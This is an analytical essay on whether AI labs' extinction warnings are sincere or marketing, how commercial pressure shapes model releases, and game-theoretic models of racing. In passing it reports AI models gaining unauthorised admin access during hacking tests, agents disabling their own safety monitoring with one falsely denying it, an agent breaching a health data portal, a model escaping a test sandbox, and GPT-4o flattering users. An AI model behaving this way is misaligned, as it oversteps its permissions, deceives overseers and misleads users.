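Seymour's essay in Jacobin gives a reason to think that the warnings are false as well as convenient. Stories about AI killing everyone usually involve a machine that acquires a goal its designers did not intend. Seymour replies that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and that researchers mistake a pattern in its behaviour for a cause of it. But a model can do harm whether or not it has goals. In the prospectus, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during tests of their hacking ability. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were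 pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, which fits Seymour's account. The break-ins still happened, although they were very far from the extinction described in the warnings.

The competing explanations make different predictions about what companies and their staff will do.

| Explanation of the warnings | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Companies warn in order to sell | More warnings before fundraising, mostly in sales material; insiders who don't lose money by warning |
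| The speakers believe them | Warnings from before there was a product; people who warn at their own expense |
| They bring in money, whatever the speakers believe | Investors or customers who pay more after a warning than they otherwise would |
| Lawyers want protection from lawsuits | Many warnings in the prospectus, in cautious language, whether or not they help to sell shares |

Several of the explanations could be right at once. The predictions about timing are hard to test because when a developer raises money almost every year, any warning will come within months of a funding round. Anthropic, for example, showed its commercial two months after one funding round and four months before its IPO. A proper test would compare the number of warnings each month with funding dates, but nobody appears to have published one.

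The early history gives some support to the view that the warnings were sincere. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) answers the charge against Elon Musk by noting that he gave $10 million to keep AI beneficial two years before anyone made this accusation. It is more relevant that he gave the money in early 2015, before he helped to found OpenAI, since a motive can exist before anyone notices it. According to Jacobin, fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI. The warnings can't have begun as advertising for ChatGPT, which did not yet exist, but they were already helping a new organisation attract donors and staff.

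The beliefs of each company's leaders seem to explain who warned of danger better than the need for capital does, although three or four companies are too few to establish this. Google DeepMind has a rich parent, yet its head, Demis Hassabis, joined Altman and Amodei in signing a May 2023 statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Meta was also rich, but its chief scientist was dismissing such dangers. If the need for capital were the main cause of the warnings, DeepMind should have been about as quiet as Meta.

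### A resignation before the shares vested

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on the social network X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as writing that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Coxon said that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that 100 million people had seen the posts, and by September 13 paddo put the number of views at 169 million. (One person can account for several views.)

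Anthropic didn't try to discredit Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 10%. Amodei also said he mostly agreed with Coxon, as paddo reports, but his own plan was for Anthropic to keep developing AI. A chief executive who shared Coxon's fears might respond like this, but so might one who thought the warning did the company no harm.

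Coxon's finances are better evidence. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. The shares would have become his two months later, in early November, shortly before the IPO. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said. A person staging a publicity stunt would have waited for the shares, so his early departure is strong evidence that he believed his own warning.

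He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would benefit if frightening stories made all AI look powerful. But he accused OpenAI by name and invited public attention of the kind that leads to regulation, so protecting his investment seems an unlikely motive. Mills notes that other researchers have resigned over safety, particularly from Google, but presumably after their shares had vested.

Coxon's sincerity doesn't show that he was right. In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, Jones (2026) complains that Coxon gave little detail about how extinction would happen and no evidence for it. Coxon predicted that pressure to race would lead developers to cut corners, and an insider's view of that is worth hearing. But he reported no misconduct that anyone could check, and he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors.

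His sincerity doesn't show that Anthropic gained nothing, either, since a company can benefit from its employees' honest fears. These fears go back well before the IPO. The journalist Kevin Roose, who visited Anthropic in 2023, found that dread was a dominant theme. He felt like a food writer at a trendy new restaurant whose kitchen staff wanted to talk only about food poisoning. Such dread would be hard to stage across a whole office, so a purely cynical explanation is unlikely. But it does less to explain why executives let staff speak so freely, or why Anthropic bought airtime for a picture of a cemetery.

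### What Anthropic told people buying its shares

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. Investors can sue a company for leaving out an important risk it knew about, but they rarely sue over a warning that proved too gloomy. Lawyers therefore have good reason to include every danger they can think of, and one would expect the prospectus to mention extinction even if doing so put investors off.

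Mills counted 69,800 words in the risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing. That is about 30% of the filing, according to Chakravorti (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. Meta's risk section was 15,600 words when it filed for its IPO. But the one from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, was 50,400, so a long list of risks doesn't necessarily mean an especially frightening product.

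Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls the filing's risk factors perhaps the wildest disclosures ever from a company going public. Nolan stresses the statement that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and the admission that people worry about this even "within our organization". Anthropic also told investors that its models increasingly carry out its safety research, that it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned, and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

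Mowshowitz read the same document and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary, and plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He thinks the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business.

Both accounts can be right, because the warning is extreme for a prospectus but mild compared with what Anthropic's own leaders have said. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. None of the passages that Nolan, Mills and Ortutay quote from the filing gives a probability. If Anthropic had thought that predictions of doom attracted shareholders, it could have used Amodei's number. If Mowshowitz is right about the tone, Anthropic held back even though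 the law gave it strong reason to be frank, which suggests that it expected franker language to put investors off. But tone is a matter of judgement, and Mills found the document "unusually candid".

The parts of the prospectus meant to persuade investors are more mixed. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic describes its commitment to safety and its duty to balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose, which is close to the message of the television commercial. In their letter to investors, which Ortutay quotes, the founders wrote that AI harnesses cognition itself and that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". Here the danger does illustrate the power, as the critics say.

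In its IPO filing, Anthropic treated danger as a business risk. *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a passage saying that flaws could spread undetected from one generation of Claude to the next, which could affect the company's ability to deploy its most useful models. Chakravorti objects that the filing leaves out harm to everyone else, never mentions workers losing their skills, and should be accompanied by a "Public Risk Statement". The narrow focus isn't surprising, since a prospectus exists to tell shareholders how they might lose money. But Anthropic also told investors that its own public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". Its lawyers evidently saw the warnings as a possible liability, even if its marketing staff saw them as a sales pitch.

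### Who has measured the response?

DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) points out that investors bought $81.3 billion of shares despite the warnings, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. The warnings did not ruin the sale, but these figures can't show whether they helped, because the same investors also learned that quarterly revenue had grown twelvefold in a year.

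The growth of investment since 2023 is also hard to attribute to warnings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of extinction caused it and offers a simpler explanation. ChatGPT made people want to invest in AI, and the faster development that followed made more people worry about extinction. Warnings and investment would then rise together even if warnings had persuaded no one to invest.

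To separate these effects, a researcher would need prices from just before and just after an important warning. Anthropic had no listed shares when Coxon posted, but people were already betting on its value in prediction markets. Mowshowitz reports that these markets implied a fall of about 4% in that value on news of its third-quarter revenue. A similar check for the days after September 8 would be a useful start, though other news that week would complicate it. In a cleaner test, researchers could show investors or corporate buyers the same description of a model, add a warning for a random half, and ask what they would pay. There seems to be no published study of either kind.

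So far there are only impressions to go on. Two days after Coxon resigned, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor" and wrote a mock version for the lawyers. The joke depends on the idea that a company about to sell shares would rather not discuss this risk, whereas the critics claim that such warnings work as advertising.

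Pollsters have measured public opinion more thoroughly. In a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) reports this result and compares five surveys, all of which found more negative than positive views. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% held that view, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. Jones cites a figure of 89% public support for regulation from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, but suspects that developers who ask for regulation want to burden their rivals.

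If the warnings are advertising, they have not made the public like AI. Public hostility is also a financial risk for developers. Anthropic listed opposition to data centres among its risks, and told investors that a serious accident at any developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. But the polls don't show that developers' warnings caused the fear, which could also come from lost jobs, news of hacking or films. They also don't show that frightened people buy less. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and a manager who worries about extinction may still want the best coding tool. Testing Jones's complaint that constant alarms leave people unsure what to believe would require asking the same poll questions repeatedly over several years.

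The best-documented customer reaction was to Anthropic's limits on use. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Refusing a customer or restricting a release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, puts revenue at risk immediately, whereas publishing a warning costs almost nothing. The dispute therefore shows that Anthropic was willing to lose some business over safety, but it doesn't show how much talk of extinction earns or costs the company.

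## How commercial pressure affects the release of models

A developer with a finished model can sell it at once or spend more time testing it and fixing the problems found. Waiting is certain to reduce revenue, while the accident it makes less likely may never happen. Because the company bears only part of the harm from an accident, it can release too early even if its managers judge the risk correctly.

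### When is a delay worth it?

Suppose a delay costs C and lowers the probability of an accident from p₀ to p₁. An accident would cost the company L and cause external harm of E. The company gains from waiting if

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

but society as a whole gains if

(p₀ − p₁) × (L + E) > C

Suppose that delaying a model's release would cost the company $2 billion and cut the probability of an accident from 2% to 1%. An accident would cost the company $50 billion and other people $500 billion. On average, the delay would save the company 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion. That is less than the delay costs, so the company releases the model. But the delay would save everyone together 1% of $550 billion, or $5.5 billion, which is $3.5 billion more than it costs.

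In this example the company wouldn't wait even if testing removed the risk entirely, since that would save it only $1 billion. It would wait if it expected to pay for more than 30% of the harm to others, because its own loss would then be over $200 billion. It would also wait if it expected an accident to reduce its market value by that amount. A 15% fall in the share price would cost the shareholders of a $1.5 trillion company $225 billion, so a very valuable developer may choose caution even without legal liability.

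The same reasoning shows how long a developer should wait before releasing a model. Trout defines the efficient level of care as the point where a little more precaution costs as much as the harm it prevents. Suppose each month of testing costs $2 billion and halves the remaining probability of harm.

| Extra month | Probability of an accident | Company saves | Everyone together saves |
|---|---|---|---|
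| First | 2% to 1% | $0.5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Second | 1% to 0.5% | $0.25 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Third | 0.5% to 0.25% | $0.13 billion | $1.4 billion |

Society would want two months of testing, and the company would choose none.

The example assumes that society loses as much from a delay as the company does. Society loses less if customers buy a rival's model in the meantime, because part of the company's loss is the rival's gain. Society may lose more if the model would have helped hospitals or found flaws in software, because the model's users also lose from the delay.

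The benefit of testing also depends on how well it works. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise a test or exploit loopholes in it. If a month of testing cut the probability only from 2% to 1.7%, the total saving would be $1.65 billion, and releasing the model without that month of testing would be better even for society.

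Developers can also release a model with restrictions. Bengio and colleagues report that several did so in 2025, adding safeguards when their tests couldn't rule out that a model would help novices make biological weapons. Such safeguards can lower the risk with little delay, though they usually block some harmless requests too.

### What makes waiting expensive

Anthropic's computing commitments for the year from October 2026 average $5.9 billion a month. It owes most of this whether or not a new model is ready, so a delay costs it the revenue that idle machines would have earned. At the third-quarter rate of 58 cents of computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, leaving a fifth of the capacity idle for a month would mean about $2 billion in lost sales. A developer that can keep its machines busy serving customers of the old model loses much less by waiting.

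A developer loses more by delaying a release when a rival launches a model, because a model isn't the best for long. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it twice by the middle of November, so each version was its newest for less than three months on average. A month's delay would have taken up more than a third of that time, unless Anthropic also delayed the next version.

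Funding rounds can add to the cost of delaying a release. If a successful launch raises a developer's share price by 5%, and the developer then sells $20 billion of shares, its existing owners save about $1 billion by launching before the sale. Public promises matter too, because customers and investors notice a missed date. In October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot promised to publish the weights (the numbers that make up the model) of Kimi K3.1 Pro by November 4. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the next day that it had kept the promise. An early promise can also be expensive when the product isn't ready, as Apple's $250 million settlement over Siri shows.

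### Shorter tests and late documents in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reports that testing time fell from months to days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and sometimes less than a week for newer models, and quotes a current tester who called the change "reckless". All three articles retell the same investigation, so they don't confirm one another.

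The eight people's accounts are fairly strong evidence that testing time fell, but weaker evidence of why. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor may need less testing than GPT-4 did. But efficiency doesn't explain why testers would complain of too few resources. The articles connect the cut to competition with Google, Meta and xAI, which is plausible, though no article quotes an internal instruction to test less to beat a rival.

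Developers also released models that year before publishing safety documents, or without publishing them at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the first version experimental. About three weeks later it published a model card, which describes a model's abilities and test results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without such a document, explaining that the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card about six weeks later.

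If the document is missing at release, outsiders can't check the company's tests before people start using the model, though the company may still have run them. The idea that developers rush because they need investors' money is harder to apply to Google's delay, since Alphabet could pay for Gemini from its profits. Either a wish to keep up with rivals or disorganisation would explain all three cases.

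### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively and endorsed bad ideas, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI began to restore the earlier version three days later.

In an account published on May 2, OpenAI traced the fault partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy. It trusted the users' ratings and later called that the wrong decision.

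More time would have helped only if OpenAI had used it to follow up the testers' doubts. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention a deadline, a rival or a funding round, and there is no public evidence that any of these set the release date. Commercial influence is easier to see in what the company measured. People tend to return to a product that pleases them, so high approval ratings are useful for business even when users give them because the model flatters them.

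The episode also shows why a developer may reasonably test some updates for less time. OpenAI ran the model on its own computers and could withdraw it within days. Being able to withdraw a model lowers both L and E when harm builds up slowly and someone notices it, but helps little when the harm has already been done, for example if the model has emptied a bank account.

### Agents with access to people's accounts

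OpenAI launched Dots, its personal agents, for its more expensive subscriptions in September 2026, and on December 2 opened them to people paying $20 a month. Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026) reports that, without waiting for a request, Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through accounts the user connects. By then Meta had a competing agent, Muse. Meta's chief executive said more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had signed up for it within a month and a half.

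OpenAI was disclosing accidents with agents over the same period. It had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by October 16, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the breach happened in June but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

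On October 20, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Six weeks later, OpenAI offered Dots to its $20 subscribers.

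That sequence is public, but the reason for the date isn't. OpenAI had a strong financial motive, because its revenue had stalled that autumn. But it may have fixed the faults or used different safeguards for Dots, and nothing public shows that Dots caused any of the disclosed incidents. Starting with a smaller group of customers was a precaution, though it would also have suited a company short of computing power.

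A staged launch is much better at revealing common faults than rare ones. If a fault seriously harms one user in a million each month, a developer with 100,000 early users would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it in any month. With 50 million users, the same fault would harm about 50 people a month. Early customers could therefore have an excellent experience while OpenAI learned little about the worst accidents.

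### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. It gave the model to Project Glasswing, a group of companies and software developers, so they could find and repair flaws in important software. The Decoder reported that about 50 organisations had access. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it wasn't selling commercially.

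Anthropic cited hacking ability as its reason for limiting the release of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported that the model could find unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser and write exploits, programs that use a flaw to attack. In one experiment, they gave models flaws in Firefox that Mozilla had already fixed in a newer version. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a complete one the next morning.

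Finding a flaw helps both defenders and attackers, but a finished exploit saves an attacker most of the work. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) called the model's ability to develop exploits one of Anthropic's main reasons for limiting its release. The timing also mattered, because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired in April. A general release would have let attackers find the same flaws before the software's owners fixed them.

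Anthropic could not publish details of unfixed flaws, so outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Carlini and colleagues partly addressed this by publishing digital fingerprints of reports they were keeping secret. When they later publish a report, anyone can check it against its fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had it in April.

Commentators disagreed about whether Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos for publicity. Marcus argued in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the model was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors and that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work. The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Others suspected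 that Anthropic couldn't afford to run the model for everyone, according to AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Safety Claims for Mythos Preview Face Developer Pushback*.

Outside tests mostly support Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The British government's AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks (AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). But the model couldn't reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a likely range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, was about three months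 ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos.

The evidence for a leap in models' ability to find software flaws is less clear. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations in May was 262% above the 2025 average. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with as much funding. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used program that its maintainers had already checked with other AI tools.

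The publicity was still probably valuable. Anthropic raised $65 billion the next month, and $100 million of free use is small by comparison. But its revenue also more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, which would have raised its valuation without any announcement about hacking. The tests show that the security reason for the unusual launch was real, but they can't show how much the publicity mattered to the people who planned it.

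### What changed before the wider sale

Nine weeks later, on June 9, Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale as Claude Fable 5. It sold the same model to Glasswing members as Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards.

| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5, June | Mythos 5, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | About 50 organisations | Anyone | Organisations that already had Mythos Preview |
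| Requests about hacking | Answered | Passed to a weaker model | Answered |
| Price per million tokens of output | Over $100 | $50 | $50 |

The main change was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that detect dangerous requests. When they flag a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also began keeping records of all use for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests.

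Anthropic let everyone use Fable 5 but limited Mythos 5, the version that answers questions about hacking, to vetted organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) makes the distinction in its title. Marcus overlooks it in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* when he remarks that a model once too dangerous to release had suddenly become safe enough, just as companies were limiting what they spent on AI. The restriction also counts against the theory that Anthropic limited access only because of computing costs. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same model at the same price, so a shortage of chips can't explain why only one is restricted.

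Because Anthropic was short of computing power, it included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks, after which subscribers would have to pay extra until the company had enough capacity. If Anthropic was already short in April, holding back Mythos Preview cost it less than it would have cost a developer with spare capacity.

Marcus has a better case on the speed of release. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It chose to block most questions about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, instead of waiting for more precise classifiers. This choice made Fable less useful to biologists, among others, and let Anthropic start earning revenue sooner.

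The release also depended more on the classifiers than on fixes to the world's software. Under Anthropic's disclosure rules, a flaw that it reported to the software's owner on April 7 could stay secret until August 20, well after Fable 5 went on sale. People offered rewards for getting around the safeguards spent more than 1,000 hours trying and found no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that defeats the safeguards for any request. But the AI Security Institute made progress towards one in what Anthropic called "a brief initial testing window". Anthropic released the model anyway, reasoning that it could make such attacks slow and expensive enough to catch. That decision may have been sensible, but it would have been better informed if the government's testers had had longer access.

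Governments also affected release dates. Anthropic later suspended access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* announcements, it restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations after the US government gave its approval and lifted export controls. By late 2026 it was selling its newest version, Mythos 5.2, for $40 per million output tokens, still only to vetted organisations. Anthropic has therefore kept the strongest hacking abilities off general sale for at least seven months, through an IPO and several new versions. This is hard to explain as a publicity stunt, though Anthropic also makes money by selling to vetted security teams.

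### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the cost of forgetting how to hack

Moonshot took a different approach because it was about to release its model's weights publicly. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model privately and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw the downloaded copies. A filter like Anthropic's would cover only the people who use Moonshot's own service.

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the data and practice tasks used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company said it aimed to avoid releasing weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). To measure the effect, it also tested a similar version without the removal. On the company's test of finding and exploiting real flaws, the unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81.0%.

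The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot therefore gave up about a sixth of the improvement and released the rest. The released model is much better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because general programming skill carries over.

Constantin also reports a score of 85.7% for V4.1-Flash, an open model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The released version of Kimi scores just below that, and the unfiltered version would have scored above it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim. An attacker gains little from a new open model if a better one is already available. But the rule lets every developer match the most dangerous model that anyone has released, so it keeps that level of danger from rising only while all developers follow it.

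The filtering seems to have done little commercial harm. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on a test of coding agents, close to the 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model came second only to Opus 5.5 on Artificial Analysis's general index. Moonshot says the filtered model kept its general coding skills, but it doesn't appear to have published the unfiltered version's scores on ordinary tasks, which would show what customers lost.

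Moonshot had other reasons to be careful. *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (OECD, 2026) describes how, during tests in Britain, Kimi K3 escaped from a closed environment to the internet through a configuration error. British and American government testers found that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. A week before the launch, China had proposed to ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious software.

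Moonshot must have prepared its training data before China published that proposal, so the proposal probably didn't cause the decision unless the company knew of it in advance. The earlier incidents could have caused it. Whatever the motive, this is the clearest public case of a developer measuring how much of a dangerous ability it gave up and then releasing the weaker version.

### Does hype move release dates?

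A developer that promotes a model before it is ready may feel obliged to deliver. OpenAI promoted o3 in December 2024 by citing its FrontierMath score. On April 4, 2025, Altman wrote that the model would come out in a couple of weeks. The report about shortened tests appeared on April 11, and OpenAI released o3 on April 16. This timing is consistent with the promise having led OpenAI to shorten the tests. But Google had launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, and OpenAI had announced a $40 billion funding round on March 31, so pressure from a competitor or from investors could also explain the shortened tests.

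A public release date clearly makes a delay harder, but it didn't stop OpenAI from postponing an open-weight model in July 2025. The company had planned to release the model the following week, but Altman said that it needed more safety tests and that nobody could take the weights back once they were out. OpenAI released it in August.

To find out whether promised release dates usually shorten safety testing, a researcher would need at least three dates for each model: when training ended, when safety testers received it and when customers did. The most direct approach would compare models whose release date the company announced before testing finished with models that had no announced date. If promises shorten testing, the first group should have been tested for less time, after adjusting for how capable each model was and whether a rival had just launched. Adjusting for capability is essential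 because companies promote their most capable models most, and those probably need the longest tests.

Comparing companies would help to separate the effect of promises from the effect of needing money. If needing money shortens testing, OpenAI should test for less time than Anthropic, which has had plenty of cash since its IPO, and Google DeepMind, which can rely on Alphabet's profits.

Such a study would take years to give a firm answer. Suppose testing times vary with a standard deviation of 20 days, and a promised date shortens them by 10 days on average. A researcher would need about 63 models with a promised date and 63 without one to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If four developers each released six models a year, collecting 126 would take more than five years, and developers rarely publish the dates needed. Internal messages could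 settle individual cases much sooner, and shareholder lawsuits sometimes make such messages public.

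## Why developers race and when they would slow down together

A developer that delays a model loses less if its rivals wait too, so each company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. In game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, a set of choices is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own. This can be true even when every player dislikes the result.

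### Racing to the Precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

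A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

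s × e/μ = 1/n, or s = μ/(e × n)

with s never going above 1. For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, this gives a safety level of one half and a 50% chance of disaster. With five teams the chance is 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
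|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both make this race more dangerous. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close behind. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by e, the level of enmity, so a leader far ahead can be more careful.

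Extra teams generally raise the risk, but they lower it when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, merging projects and favouring lines of research in which cutting corners saves little time.

The model has one race and one winner. *AI race*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the model fits any technology whose first developer takes a disproportionate share of the benefits. AI is not obviously such a technology so far, since Anthropic and OpenAI both earn billions of dollars a quarter. In the model, precautions only slow a team down, but a commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that an AI may need some safety to work in the real world at all.

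"Enmity" sounds like hatred, but money can produce it as well. Because of limited liability, shareholders whose company goes bankrupt lose the same amount whether a rival or an accident ruined it. For a company that has staked everything on winning, their e is close to 1 even if they wish the rival well. (They might still prefer to live in a world without the accident.)

### A game with two companies

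A smaller game shows more clearly when a company gains by racing. Companies A and B each choose to go carefully or fast, and the winner gets a prize V. Each has an even chance of winning if they make the same choice, but if they differ, the fast one wins 80% of the time. The winner causes an accident with probability 5% if it went carefully and 20% if it went fast. An accident destroys the prize, and each company loses L.

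| A's choice | B's choice | A's chance of winning | Chance of an accident | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50% | 5% | 0.475V − 0.05L |
| Fast | Careful | 80% | 17% | 0.64V − 0.17L |
| Careful | Fast | 20% | 17% | 0.19V − 0.17L |
| Fast | Fast | 50% | 20% | 0.4V − 0.2L |

In the second row, for example, A wins 80% of the time and avoids an accident in 80% of those cases, which gives 0.64V. The chance of an accident is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17.

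If B is careful, A does better by going fast when

0.64V − 0.17L > 0.475V − 0.05L, so 0.165V > 0.12L, or L < 1.375V

If B goes fast, A does better by going fast too when

0.4V − 0.2L > 0.19V − 0.17L, so 0.21V > 0.03L, or L < 7V

Each company therefore does better to go fast if L is below 1.375V, and to go carefully if L is above 7V, whatever the other does. Between those values, each does best to match the other.

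Both companies always prefer the first row of the table to the last. When L is below 1.375V they race anyway, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. For middle values of L, trust can be enough to make both careful. If L is 3V, A should be careful as long as it thinks B is at least 38% likely to be careful. If L is 2V, that threshold rises to 67%.

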